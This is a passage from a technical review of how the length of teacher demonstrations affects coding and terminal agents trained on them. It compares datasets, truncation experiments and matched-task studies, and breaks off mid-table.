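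Pi and colleagues also doubled the training limit to 65,536 tokens to fit more of the long runs. The student then scored 10.3% or 11.9%, depending on the method used to extend its context, compared with 13.0% for the standard setup. With margins of error of about two points, these differences are not significant. Pi and colleagues conclude that most of the good runs already fit and that the longest ones tend to be noisy. The test provides little evidence about longer demonstrations in general, because the higher limit changed only the minority of runs that had exceeded the old one.

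Newer training recipes have much higher length limits. The Nanbeige lab raised its limit from 64,000 to 128,000 and then 256,000 tokens over three stages of fine-tuning. Agent data rose from 5.7% of the training tokens in the first stage to 68.9% in the last.

### The main datasets compared

The table lists the main software and terminal datasets. The SWE-smith row comes from Together AI's comparison of open datasets. SWE-ZERO and SWE-HERO are Ludwig and colleagues' larger and smaller datasets, respectively. A dash means the works cited here give no figure.

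| Dataset | Teacher | Trajectories | Turns | Training context (tokens) | Step cap | Success filter | User replies during run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 491 | Mean 19 | 32,768 | 30 or 50 | Yes | No |
| SWE-smith | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21,513 of 49,897 after filtering | – | 32,768 | – | – | No |
| SWE-Master | MiniMax-M2, GLM-4.6 | About 60,000 | Solved runs mostly 20–60 | 80,000 | Runs over 100 dropped | Yes, and only tasks with mixed results | No |
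| SWE-Next | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5-mini | 3,693 of 8,454 | At most 40 | 32,768 | 40 | Yes | No |
| CoderForge-Preview | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 155,144 of 258,134 | Mean about 52 | 128,000 | 100 | Yes | No |
| SWE-ZERO | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 300,000 | Typically 10–30 | 128,000 | – | No | No |
| SWE-HERO | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 13,200 | Mostly 20–60 | 128,000 | – | No | No |
| Nemotron terminal corpus | DeepSeek-V3.2 | About 490,000 | – | 32,768 | – | No | No |

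The size of SWE-Master's training set is uncertain. Song and colleagues report about 60,000 instances, but their breakdown by source adds up to 12,567 trajectories. The last column is the same in every row because open coding datasets lack user messages after the opening request. Together AI acknowledges this gap, and that it limits what models can learn from them about asking questions.

Demonstrations have grown longer, from an average of 19 turns in SWE-Gym to about 52 in CoderForge. The teacher, the tasks and the step cap also changed, so comparing student models trained on the two datasets would not isolate the effect of length.

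Students do not simply adopt the length of their demonstrations. After training on SWE-Gym's 19-turn runs, a 32-billion-parameter student averaged 31.6 turns on SWE-bench Verified, up from 24.6. Song and colleagues' student dropped from about 115 turns to about 94 after training, still above the 20 to 60 turns that most of its teachers' solved runs had taken.

If these students had learned only how often runs end, both averages should have been close to the length of the demonstrations. The comparison is rough because the demonstrations contain only solved runs, while the students' averages include failures. SWE-Gym's student also got stuck repeating an action on 24% of the tasks, which would lengthen its runs for reasons unrelated to persistence.

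### Pipelines that shorten trajectories on purpose

Han and colleagues consider much of the length of ordinary demonstrations wasteful, because even successful teacher models reread files, repeat tests and make edits they later discard. They therefore build each SWE-TRACE demonstration one step at a time, aiming for the shortest successful path.

Because Han and colleagues create the bugs themselves, they know which tests matter and which code needs repair. At each step, the teacher proposes several possible actions of five kinds: locating the fault, inspecting code, editing, validating and summarising. A checking program with access to the hidden answer tries each action in a separate copy of the environment and gives it a score:

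S = λ₁Δ_test + λ₂Δ_scope + λ₃Δ_patch + λ₄Δ_info − λ₅C_tok − λ₆C_red

The first four terms reward better test results, movement towards the relevant code, agreement with the known repair and useful debugging information. The last two penalise long actions and redundant ones, such as rerunning the tests without a meaningful edit in between. The λ values set the weight of each term. The action with the highest score enters the trajectory, and the process repeats until the bug is fixed or the budget runs out.

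A second pass deletes steps that the final result does not need, including exploratory edits that the teacher later overwrote. In the calendar run, it could delete the hasty edit in turn 4 and the failed February test, so the teacher would appear to write the correct code at once. The demonstration would be shorter but would no longer contain any revision.

Han and colleagues compared students trained on ordinary successful runs with students trained on the shortened ones, using SWE-bench Verified.

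| Student | Demonstrations | Tasks solved | Average steps | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | Ordinary | 33.6% | 74 | 33.0 million |
| 4 billion parameters | Shortened | 37.8% | 66 | 25.9 million |
| 30 billion parameters | Ordinary | 56.4% | 77 | 37.2 million |
| 30 billion parameters | Shortened | 59.2% | 69 | 26.3 million |

Both students solved more tasks and took about a tenth fewer steps. Their token use fell further, by 22% and 29%, so they also used fewer tokens per step. These results are evidence against the idea that longer demonstrations make better agents regardless of what the extra turns contain.

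These results are less informative about early stopping. The checking program changed which actions the student saw as well as how many, so the improvement may come from better choices. Han and colleagues also do not report how long the demonstrations were before and after shortening, so the eight-step drop cannot be related to a particular change in the training data. The average does not distinguish less wandering from more premature stops, though the higher scores suggest that less wandering was the main effect.

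Trajectories can be shortened without removing revision. The Nanbeige lab also removes loops and redundant actions from its software trajectories, but it tries to preserve the essential steps of debugging and recovery. When a successful run still contains a bad turn, the lab keeps that turn in the history but excludes it from the training loss. Applied to the calendar run, this method would train the student to make the repair in turn 7 but not the hasty edit in turn 4, which would remain in its context.

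### What "long-horizon" means

Researchers use "long-horizon" for runs of very different sizes. Han and colleagues apply it to tasks that may take tens to hundreds of steps. Song and colleagues use it for fine-tuning on runs of at most 100 turns and 80,000 tokens. Together AI uses it for a dataset whose median run has about 38,000 tokens.

A third measure, the basis of METR's work, is how long a skilled person would need for the same task. Dataset builders mostly report turns and tokens, so the best available clue to human time is the size of the fixes. The average SWE-Gym fix changes about 70 lines, and Liang and colleagues typically limit fixes to 200 lines. Changes of that size probably take a developer who knows the project minutes or hours, not days.

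After further training, Han and colleagues' larger agent took about 22 minutes and 70 actions per task. At that pace, an eight-hour run would take roughly 1,500 actions, which is 15 times CoderForge's step cap and almost 30 times its average solved run. At 800 tokens per action, the run would produce a record of about 1.2 million tokens, more than four times the longest context in the Nanbeige lab's training.

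An agent may finish a person's day of work in far less than eight hours, so a day-long task may take fewer than 1,500 actions. But even 300 actions, a fifth as many, would exceed every step cap in the table.

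## Experiments that cut the same trajectories at different lengths

Datasets differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of length. Dang and colleagues avoided this problem by training copies of one model on the same trajectories and changing only the supervision horizon, or how much of each trajectory they kept. Longer horizons made the copies more successful, up to a point. It is much less clear that they made the copies less likely to stop early.

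### How the experiment worked

Dang and colleagues took about 59,400 of DeepSeek-V3.2's trajectories from the Nemotron terminal corpus and made four versions of the data, cutting every trajectory at 4,096, 8,192, 12,288 or 16,384 tokens (4K, 8K, 12K and 16K). They trained a student on each version, using Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Each student made two passes through its data, with the same training settings.

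Each student then made eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench 1.0, the predecessor of the benchmark that Pi and colleagues used. Repeated attempts show whether a student solves a task reliably or only occasionally.

Dang and colleagues used only complete trajectories, citing Pi and colleagues as a precedent, although Pi and colleagues got their best results without this filter. The filter keeps failures in which the teacher finished with a wrong answer, but removes runs that the teacher never finished, probably including some of its longest unsuccessful attempts. Failed trajectories can be useful for training. In *Terminal-World* (2026), which also trains terminal agents, dropping them lowered scores more than shrinking the dataset did, perhaps because failures cover harder tasks and contain more error correction.

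### Success rose until 12K

| | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved at least six times out of eight | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Tasks solved only once or twice | 15 | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| Training time (hours) | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |

Most of the gain up to 12K came from solving the same tasks more reliably, but a few tasks became solvable only with a longer horizon. The clearest example is crack-7z-hash. The 4K and 8K students never solved it, while the 12K student solved it four times and the 16K student five times. Their runs on it averaged 27 and 33 turns, respectively.

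Total successes barely changed between 12K and 16K, but results on many individual tasks did. Of the 34 tasks that at least one of the four students solved, 11 improved, adding 18 successes, and 13 got worse, losing 19.

The same students showed the same pattern on two other benchmarks. Successes went from 44 to 55, 65 and then 64 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and from 96 to 118, 139 and then 137 on OpenThoughts-TBLite. The plateau is therefore not specific to one set of tasks, though it could be specific to these students. The reported margins of two to three successes come from repeating the evaluation four times, so they do not measure how much the results would change if the researchers trained the students again.

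The random seed can change which length appears best. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) ran each of their coding-agent experiments with three seeds. When they tested how much of a trajectory to keep, two seeds favoured one answer and the third favoured another by 2.2 percentage points. The rise from 78 successes to 111 is probably too large to be noise, but 12K beat 16K by only three tasks, a difference that could be noise.

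Cutting trajectories shorter also gives the student less text to learn from. All four students received about 29,700 weight updates, but the 16K student's updates drew on up to four times as much text as the 4K student's. Pi and colleagues found that more training data kept improving students of this size, so quantity may explain part of the rise. The corpus is large enough that a control could have given the 4K student extra trajectories until the totals matched. Quantity does not explain the plateau, because the 16K student saw more text than the 12K student and did no better.

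### What the cutoff counts

Dang and colleagues describe the cutoff in one passage as a number of response tokens, which cover only the text the student learns to produce. In another, they describe it as the first part of the whole trajectory, which also includes the task description and all terminal output.

The second reading is more likely. *Arguments*, part of the documentation for their training toolkit, LLaMA-Factory, defines the cutoff as the maximum number of input tokens. By default, the toolkit does not train the student to produce the prompts, but the prompts still count toward that limit.

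If the length limits count all tokens, the shortest demonstrations, cut at 4,096 tokens, had only about four or five turns, and those cut at 16,384 had about 16 to 20. These estimates are rough because they assume 800 to 1,000 tokens per turn, as in the coding datasets in the previous section, and terminal turns may be shorter. If the limits count only responses, every cut leaves more turns.

### Did short horizons cause premature stopping?

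Dang and colleagues conclude that they did. The most direct test would be to count the failed runs in which a student declared the task complete. These runs are easy to identify in the harness, Terminus 2, because the agent finishes by setting a "task_complete" field to true in its reply. But the researchers do not report this count for the four cuts.

They do give the average length of successful runs, but this leaves out most premature stops because a student that quits early usually fails. These averages do not rise steadily with the horizon. The 12K student's successful runs averaged 10.8 turns, the fewest of any student, including the 4K and 8K students.

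A few task-level averages are more useful because they seem to include failures. One of them is 32.5 turns for a task that the student solved only once, and a single run cannot last half a turn. All the figures are also consistent with averages over eight runs. For three tasks, they are available for every student:

| Task | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| modernize-fortran-build | 2 successes, 10.5 turns | 3 successes, 15.5 turns | 3 successes, 11.6 turns | 7 successes, 12.9 turns |
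| simple-web-scraper | 2 successes, 6.9 turns | 8 successes, 7.4 turns | 3 successes, 7.3 turns | 5 successes, 9.3 turns |
| vim-terminal-task | 4 successes, 28.3 turns | 5 successes, 13.0 turns | 1 success, 18.8 turns | 3 successes, 23.1 turns |

The 4K student had the shortest runs on the first two tasks, though only by about half a turn on the second. On vim-terminal-task it had the longest runs, more than twice as long as the 8K student's, which would not happen if it had simply learned to be brief.

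The researchers also read the runs on simple-web-scraper, a task where the agent has to notice and repair a corrupted data file. They describe three ways the 4K student failed after seeing the bug. Sometimes it dismissed the problem as acceptable, which fits premature stopping. Other times it edited the report made from the file instead of the file itself, or kept working on an unrelated error until its budget ran out.

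Some of the 4K student's failures look like early stopping, but nobody has shown how common these were. They also have at least two possible causes besides learning to be brief.

One is that cutting a trajectory can remove its ending. Judging by the sample sizes in a later experiment by the same researchers, about two-thirds of the trajectories run past 8,192 tokens, so the 8K cut removed the endings of about that many demonstrations. The 4K cut removed even more. The 4K student saw endings only from the shortest runs, which may have taught it a laxer stopping rule.

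The other possible cause is that the 4K student never trained on a long history. Its demonstrations didn't show what to do past 4,096 tokens, so in longer runs it may have reverted to how Qwen3-8B behaved before training.

Losing the ending does not have to hurt a student's scores. Shen and colleagues sorted coding trajectories by the share of their steps that fit into 32,768 tokens and trained Qwen3-32B on groups of 3,000. Students did best with trajectories that lacked only their last few steps:

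- Trajectories that were nearly complete led to a score of 43.0% on SWE-bench Verified.
- Trajectories that fit completely led to 40.6%.
- A random sample of cut trajectories led to 37.5%.

Shen and colleagues suspect that the slightly longer trajectories come from harder tasks, and that the final steps mostly deal with submitting the patch. Their groups contain different trajectories, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of cutting them. It also does not measure when the students stopped. It does show that demonstrations without endings can produce a good coding agent.

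### A case for longer supervision and a case against it

In modernize-fortran-build, the agent has to get an old program to compile. The build always fails at first, so every success involves a repair. The 4K student succeeded twice in eight attempts, the 8K student three times, and the 16K student seven times. The 16K student's runs were 2.4 turns longer than the 4K student's but 2.6 turns shorter than the 8K student's. Dang and colleagues conclude that the 16K student made better repairs, not just more repair attempts. This is consistent with the idea that the later parts of demonstrations teach students how to recover.

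But this result comes from only one task, which the researchers chose as an example from several dozen. If the 8K and 16K students were equally good at it, a gap as large as three against seven would still occur by chance about one time in eight.

Longer supervision seems to have hurt performance on vim-terminal-task. Going from 8K to 16K cut successes from five to three and lengthened the average run from 13.0 to 23.1 turns. Dang and colleagues treat this as over-persistence. But a difference of two successes is within the noise by their own standard, and the 4K student averaged 28.3 turns, so longer demonstrations did not consistently produce longer runs.

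Better evidence of over-persistence comes from the simple-web-scraper task. In several failed runs, the 16K student wrote a working script, noticed a minor formatting issue, and then either kept correcting it or introduced an error that broke the script. However, the same student sometimes checked its output only roughly and finished while defects remained, so one horizon could produce both over-persistence and premature stopping on the same task.

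Across all tasks, the 16K student's successful runs averaged 12.7 turns, about two more than the 12K student's. The 8K student had 11 successful runs of 20 or more turns, spread over 6 tasks, while the 16K student had 21, spread over 12. Some of these extra turns were useful, because tasks such as crack-7z-hash need long runs. A student that starts solving such tasks will have a higher average even if its runs on other tasks are no longer than before.

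Others were clearly unnecessary. The 16K student solved fix-pandas-version in all eight attempts but took 17.5 turns on average. Another student, trained on 16K demonstrations by a different method described below, solved it just as reliably and averaged 9.9 turns.

### Two ways of counting recoveries

Dang and colleagues also counted how often a student succeeded after something had gone wrong, using two different methods.

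The automatic method searches the terminal output for error messages such as "command not found" or "FAILED". If a successful run contains one, the run counts as a recovery. This captures many harmless events, such as the failing test that confirms the bug in the calendar example.

The manual method covers 36 tasks. For each successful run, the researchers judged whether the agent had anticipated the task's main pitfall or had run into it and then repaired the damage.

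| | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic: successes without an error | 17 | 25 | 29 | 27 |
| Automatic: successes after an error | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Automatic: share after an error | 78% | 74% | 74% | 75% |
| Manual: pitfall avoided | 42 | 53 | 56 | 54 |
| Manual: pitfall hit and repaired | 27 | 38 | 41 | 42 |
| Manual: share repaired | 39% | 42% | 42% | 44% |

At 4K, most successes are recoveries by the automatic count but not by the manual one. The manual count leaves out 9 of the 78 successes, far too few to explain the gap.

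The number of recoveries rises with the horizon by either method, but so does the number of successes. As a share of successes, recoveries fall slightly by the automatic method and rise slightly by the manual one. The increase from 61 to 83 recoveries is therefore weak evidence that longer supervision makes a student more likely to revise its work.

Neither method measures the revision rate as defined at the start, because calculating that rate also requires counting the errors that a student ignored or failed to repair. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the shares alone are not evidence of persistence, since some tasks always involve an error and others rarely do. They put more weight on comparisons within a single task, such as modernize-fortran-build.

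### Choosing which long trajectories to use

The plateau at 12K led Dang and colleagues to ask whether some long trajectories are better training material than others. Their bias–complexity bound suggests that late turns are useful but hard to learn from limited data, so they looked for the late turns that a student could learn most easily. Their method, selective refinement, works as follows:

1. Train a student on all trajectories, cut at 8K.
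2. Take the trajectories that continue beyond 8K. For each, calculate the average log-probability per token that this student gives to the teacher's text between 8K and the new cutoff, which is either 12K or 16K.
3. Keep the 25%, 50% or 75% of trajectories with the highest averages. These are the continuations that the student already finds most predictable.
4. Train the student for two more passes on the selected trajectories, now up to the new cutoff.

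The student trained on the most predictable 75% of trajectories at 16K did best, with 126 successes, compared with 110 for the student trained on everything at 16K in a single stage. It solved 14 tasks at least six times, up from 9, but both students solved 26 tasks at least once. Using only half of the long trajectories gave 122 successes and cut total training time by 23%.

To test whether the selection was responsible, the researchers compared these students with others whose second stage used all the long trajectories, a random sample of them, or the least predictable ones. The table shows successful attempts.

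| Long trajectories used in the second stage | New cutoff 12K | New cutoff 16K |
|---|---|---|
| No second stage (single-stage training at this cutoff) | 111 | 110 |
| All | 120 | 123 |
| Most predictable 25% | 125 | 114 |
| Random 25% | 116 | 111 |
| Least predictable 25% | 108 | 108 |
| Most predictable 75% | 119 | 126 |
| Random 75% | 118 | 122 |
| Least predictable 75% | 117 | 114 |

Selection explains little of the improvement at 16K. A second stage with all the long trajectories gave 123 successes, which accounts for 13 of the 16 extra successes, and a random 75% gave 122. Selection made a bigger difference at 12K, where the most predictable quarter gave 125 successes and a random quarter gave 116.

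The caption to these results describes only the single-stage, most predictable and least predictable students as measured, so it is unclear whether the random and "all" rows were measured too. Two-stage students also made four passes over the long trajectories they kept, two of them with the trajectories cut at 8K, while single-stage students made only two. Training a single-stage student for four passes would show whether the order of training matters or only the number of passes.

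Individual tasks also varied in ways that selection does not explain. On modernize-fortran-build at 16K, the student trained on the most predictable 75% succeeded seven times, while the student trained on the least predictable 75% succeeded once. Dang and colleagues suggest that the latter selection removed demonstrations of recovery that this task depends on. But the student trained on the least predictable 50% succeeded six times, even though its demonstrations are a subset of the least predictable 75%. Chance differences between training runs are a more likely explanation, and would also weaken the argument for longer supervision based on this task.

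Selective refinement is a useful test of whether students learn how often runs end. The second stage leaves out every trajectory that ends before 8K and cuts the others at 12K or 16K, so it contains longer demonstrations and fewer endings than single-stage training. A student that learned only how often runs end should therefore run longer.

On the two tasks for which the researchers compare run lengths, runs got shorter instead. Compared with single-stage training at 16K, adding a second stage with the most predictable half at 16K cut the average run from 14.0 turns to 7.9 on fibonacci-server and from 17.5 to 9.9 on fix-pandas-version. The student also succeeded more often on the first task and still succeeded every time on the second. These examples are hand-picked, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that longer demonstrations make agents work longer whatever the demonstrations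 contain.

### Beyond 16K

Pi and colleagues tested longer limits with the same base model and far more of the same corpus. As the previous section described, the student they trained at 65,536 tokens did no better than the one they trained at 32,768. They also took the student trained at the lower limit and extended its context only during the evaluation, using a technique called YaRN2. It scored 11.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the same as a student that had both trained and run with the extended context, so the longer demonstrations added nothing measurable when the evaluation was held constant.

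Together, the two studies suggest that an 8-billion-parameter student gains little from terminal demonstrations longer than about 12,000 tokens. This may reflect the corpus more than the effect of length, since few of the corpus's tasks seem to require hundreds of turns.

Long demonstrations can be split into pieces instead of cut short. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) wanted an agent that could reproduce the results of research papers, a task that can take more than 12 hours. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's demonstrations were too long for the student's context window, so the researchers split each one into overlapping pieces and put the task description and the reading of the paper at the start of every piece. The student therefore trained on the late turns and the ending as well as the beginning.

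After this training, the average run on PaperBench, a benchmark of such tasks, grew from 115 turns to 733, and the score rose from 38.6 to 55.9. This is by far the largest change in turn count in these experiments, but it doesn't show how much the length of the demonstrations contributed. The baseline was the same model before it had seen any demonstrations of reproducing a paper, so the student also learned a new kind of work. Early in each run, the harness also blocked the tool for ending the task, which prevents the earliest stops regardless of what the student has learned. To isolate the effect of length, the researchers would have to train another student on the same demonstrations without their later pieces.

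## Experiments that vary demonstration length on the same tasks

Cutting a trajectory short changes its content as well as its length, because it removes the later turns and often the ending. Researchers can avoid this by comparing complete demonstrations of different lengths on the same or similar tasks. In these comparisons, students trained on longer demonstrations tend to take longer themselves, but they do not solve more tasks.

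### Why the tasks and outcomes should match

Failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones, partly because hard tasks take more steps. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found this pattern in all 19 coding agents it compared on SWE-bench Verified. But on tasks that some agents solved and others did not, the successful agents took more steps than the unsuccessful ones. The relationship between length and success can therefore reverse once the task is held constant. This does not show that working longer causes success, since the more capable agents may also be more thorough.

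*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared a student trained only on runs of five or more turns with one trained on a random sample of runs, giving both the same total of about 145 million tokens. The student trained on the longer runs scored 3.5 percentage points higher on average across three benchmarks. The amount of text can't explain the difference, because the totals were equal. But the comparison doesn't match long and short runs of the same task, so the longer runs may come from harder tasks, and some of the excluded runs may be ones in which the teacher did little work.

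Using one teacher, the same tasks and only successful runs removes most of this confound. But when a teacher solves the same task in 36 steps and again in 73, the shorter run shows that the task did not require the extra 37 steps, which may be detours, errors or additional checks. Matched comparisons therefore provide little evidence about demonstrations that are long because the task is large.

### Demonstrations ranked by quality

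Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, scored the 155,144 successful runs in Together AI's CoderForge dataset with the Trajectory Quality Score, a weighted average of seven measures computed from each run's log. The largest weight, 30%, goes to whether the tool output the agent reads becomes less varied than it was at the start, which the researchers take as a sign of focus. Another 25% goes to whether the agent does what it has just said it will do. On the other five measures, a run scores higher if the agent narrows the set of files it works on, varies its tools, makes its first successful edit at a sensible point, tries something different after an error, and avoids bad patterns such as stopping early, never making a real edit, or repeating a command or an error.

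None of the measures counts steps, and the researchers rejected a candidate measure that correlated strongly with length. They then selected 1,024 runs with high scores, 1,024 with low scores and 1,024 at random. The three sets draw on the same source collections in the same proportions and cover similar numbers of tasks and projects, but the tasks are not identical, so the match is only approximate.

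The student model was Qwen3-Coder-30B, which has 30 billion parameters. The researchers trained a copy on each set using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They tested each copy on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

| | High-scoring set | Random set | Low-scoring set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per demonstration | 34.2 | 41.0 | 53.0 |
| Tokens per demonstration | 28,100 | 26,900 | 26,300 |
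| Demonstrations with a bad pattern | 1.0% | 13.6% | 64.3% |
| Steps per student run | 50.7 | 57.6 | 63.5 |
| Tasks the student solved | 27.6% | 24.8% | 21.8% |

The average demonstration is 18.8 steps longer in the low-scoring set than in the high-scoring set, and the average student run is 12.8 steps longer, which is about 0.7 extra student steps for each extra demonstration step. That ratio is about 1.0 between the high-scoring and random sets and 0.5 between the random and low-scoring sets.

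Differences in success rate explain little of this. The student trained on the low-scoring set failed 5.8 percentage points more often. If its failed runs were about 15 steps longer than its successful ones, as in Together AI's data, the extra failures would add less than one step to the average run.

The students' runs are all longer than their demonstrations, by 10 to 17 steps. A student that had learned only how often runs end would have averaged 34, 41 and 53 steps. Students may run longer because they get stuck more than their teachers do. Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*, trained small students on successful runs by GPT-4.1 and measured how closely each turn resembled an earlier turn in the same run. The students repeated themselves much more than the teacher, even on tasks from their own training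 data, and the gap grew as runs got longer. Those students had at most 8 billion parameters, so a 30-billion-parameter model may repeat itself less.

The token counts complicate the interpretation. The low-scoring demonstrations have the most steps but slightly fewer tokens, because their steps average about 500 tokens, compared with about 820 in the high-scoring set. This is partly because the researchers excluded runs of more than 32,768 tokens. A 53-step run can stay under that limit only if its steps average no more than about 620 tokens. The limit was also the main reason that only 38,382 of the successful runs remained eligible.

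A student could therefore reach these step counts without learning anything about how many steps to take. If it learned to write short steps and to stop when the history reached a certain number of tokens, it would also take more steps after training on the low-scoring set. The researchers do not report the token length of the students' runs, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Was it the length or the quality?

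The larger confound is demonstration quality. In one pair of successful runs on the same task, the high-scoring run reads the code, diagnoses the problem, plans and reviews in 36 steps. The low-scoring run takes 73 steps, many of which interrupt or kill a stalled command. A student trained on runs like the low-scoring one could run longer just by copying these habits.

Some evidence goes against the simplest version of this explanation. The researchers also scored the students' own runs for bad patterns, where 1 means a run has none. The student trained on the high-scoring set averaged 0.93 and the one trained on the low-scoring set 0.91, a much smaller difference than between their demonstrations. The students differed more on focus, scoring 0.57 and 0.48 respectively. This suggests that the additional steps came less from obvious loops than from more scattered reading.

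Two controls tested whether shorter demonstrations caused the better score. A student trained on the 1,024 shortest runs solved 24.2% of tasks, about the same as the student trained on random runs and the untrained model, which solved 24.4%, so choosing short demonstrations did not improve the score by itself. Another student, trained on high-scoring runs whose lengths matched those of the random set, solved 27.0%, so most of the gain remained.

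Both controls are less informative about length than they appear. The researchers chose the shortest runs by token count, which barely differs between the main sets, and they do not specify whether they matched lengths in tokens or steps. They also do not report how many steps either student took. The length-matched student's step count would be especially useful, because about 58 steps, like the student trained on random runs, would suggest that the length of the demonstrations determined how long it worked, while about 51 would suggest that their quality did.

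Each result, including the step counts, comes from a single training run, and earlier trials with a 7-billion-parameter student showed no stable differences between selection methods. The high-scoring set beat the random set by 14 tasks out of 500, which could partly be chance. Its 29-task lead over the low-scoring set is more convincing. Each step count is an average over many tasks, and the counts rank in the same order as the demonstration lengths.

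As a measure related to revision, the study also records whether the agent switches to a different kind of action or different files after each error. Repeating the same kind of action on the same files scores 0, and changing both completely scores 1. The high-scoring demonstrations averaged 0.83, but the student trained on them averaged 0.19, compared with 0.27 for the student trained on the random set and 0.16 for the one trained on the low-scoring set. A low score does not always mean that the agent failed to revise, since the right response to a failed edit may be another edit to the same file. Still, there is no sign that the students copied the responses to errors in their demonstrations, even though their run lengths followed the same order.

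### Demonstrations rebuilt from the known fix

The method in *From Patches to Trajectories* constructs shorter demonstrations instead of selecting them. It uses the fix that the project's own developers wrote for each bug, which neither the teacher nor the student ever sees:

1. A model works backwards from the fix and lists what an agent would have to find out or produce before it could write that fix. There are typically about 18 such items per task, such as the location of the bug or a script that reproduces it.
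2. The teacher proposes several ways to continue the current run, each ten steps long.
3. The method may rewrite one step of a proposal to steer it towards an item on the list. It rejects a rewritten step that refers to code or conclusions that the run has not yet reached.
4. Among the proposals that make enough progress, the method picks the shortest, adds its first half to the demonstration and repeats the process from there.

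The researchers discard any finished demonstration whose patch fails the tests.

In one example, a function in a Python library ignores the filter a user gives it, and the developers' fix changes one line. The ordinary teacher looks for the fault in a deeper layer of the code, spends about 100 steps there and breaks an existing test. In the rebuilt run, one rewritten step has the agent check how a neighbouring function handles filters, which leads it to the right line. The rebuilt demonstration is shorter because it includes this check, which the longer run lacked.

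To measure how rebuilding demonstrations changed their length, the researchers paired ordinary and rebuilt demonstrations of the same tasks, using GLM-5 as the teacher and including only successful runs. The average fell from 66.3 to 57 steps, a 14.0% cut. The paper gives the cut as 9.3%, but 9.3 is the difference in steps. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on the rebuilt demonstrations had runs 10.3% shorter than one trained on ordinary successful ones. The student's runs therefore shrank by about three-quarters as much as the demonstrations, whereas the paper's percentage would imply that they shrank by more.

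The comparison of student runs includes only tasks that the students solved, so the shorter runs did not stop too early. The student might still have stopped too early on some tasks it failed. Across all tasks, the cost of running the student fell by about 14%.

The student learned from more than the paired demonstrations, because the method also produces successful demonstrations for tasks that an ordinary teacher run fails. Those tasks are probably harder, and their demonstrations longer. With a different teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the complete rebuilt set averaged 72.5 steps. The student may therefore have seen demonstrations that were shorter than usual for each task but not much shorter overall. If so, the rate at which demonstrations end does not easily explain the student's shorter runs, and a more direct way of working explains them better.

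The extra tasks also account for most of the improvement in success. With GLM-5 as the teacher, the student solved 49.0% of SWE-bench Verified after training on all the rebuilt demonstrations, 38.4% after training on the ordinary ones, and 39.2% after training on a random sample of rebuilt demonstrations equal in number to the ordinary ones. With Qwen3-Coder-480B as the teacher, it solved 50.4% with all the rebuilt demonstrations, 39.6% with the ordinary ones, and 42.4% with the random sample. When the number of demonstrations was equal, the student therefore solved only 4 more tasks out of 500 with GLM-5's rebuilt demonstrations and 14 more with Qwen3-Coder-480B's. Even this advantage may come partly from new tasks, because the random sample still contains some that are missing from the ordinary set.

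The researchers also tested the method without its preference for short continuations. In step 4, they chose at random among proposals that made similar progress and kept everything else the same. The average demonstration grew from 72.5 to 77.8 steps and from 64,000 to 72,000 tokens. The student's success rate fell from 50.4% to 48.8%.

This is the study's best-controlled comparison of demonstration length, because both sets came from the same method, teacher and pool of tasks. But the drop is only eight tasks, which could be due to the choice of random seed, so the result is better evidence that 7% more steps didn't help than that they did harm. Removing the check in step 3 left demonstrations that jumped to conclusions without evidence, and this did far more damage, reducing the success rate to 43.2%. The paper doesn't report how many steps the students took in either test.

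### The shortest and longest success on each task

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, ran the most direct test of whether longer demonstrations help. Of the four teachers they had compared, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the longest runs and trained the best students, and they wanted to know whether length was the reason.

The researchers took about 1,100 hard tasks from Terminal-Lego, their collection of terminal tasks based on Stack Overflow questions, and had DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt each one five times. They put its shortest successful run on each task into one training set and its longest into another, so both sets have the same teacher, tasks and outcomes. They then used Terminal-Bench 2.0 to test the student models trained on each set, averaging three attempts at each task.

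| | Shortest successes | Longest successes |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per demonstration | 8.9 | 12.2 |
| Turns with an error | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Success rate, 8-billion-parameter student | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| Success rate, 32-billion-parameter student | 13.9% | 12.7% |

The longer demonstrations contain more errors from which the teacher recovered, but the students trained on them were slightly weaker at both sizes. If training on recoveries made agents more persistent, and persistence made them more successful, these students should have been stronger.

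The differences amount to only two or three successes. With three attempts at each of 89 tasks, the larger student's success rates correspond to about 37 and 34 successes out of 267, and the smaller one's to about 16 and 14. In a later experiment on the same pool of tasks, the smaller student scored 7.1% with a random selection of successful runs, higher than with either the shortest or the longest runs. A random selection should fall between the two in length, so differences of about a point are probably noise. Yang and colleagues conclude that extending trajectories may not effectively improve them, which fits the data better than a claim that longer ones are worse.

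The difference in length is also modest. The longer demonstrations average only 3.3 more turns, and just over one of those extra turns contains an error. When the teacher solved a task in only one of five attempts, that run is both the shortest and the longest success. The researchers do not say whether they excluded such tasks. If they didn't, the short and long sets share those runs, which would make any effect of length harder to detect.

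Neither the main text nor the appendix reports how many turns the students took. The appendix classifies the teacher's commands in detail, but not the students'. The experiment therefore cannot show whether students copied the length of their demonstrations. The harness also makes early stopping harder, because a run ends only after the agent declares the task complete in two consecutive turns. This rule could partly hide any difference in how readily the two students tried to finish.

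### Does length transfer?

The table shows each comparison as a change from longer to shorter demonstrations. It includes Han and colleagues' shortened SWE-TRACE demonstrations. A dash means the researchers do not report the figure.

| Comparison | Demonstration length | Student run length | Success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
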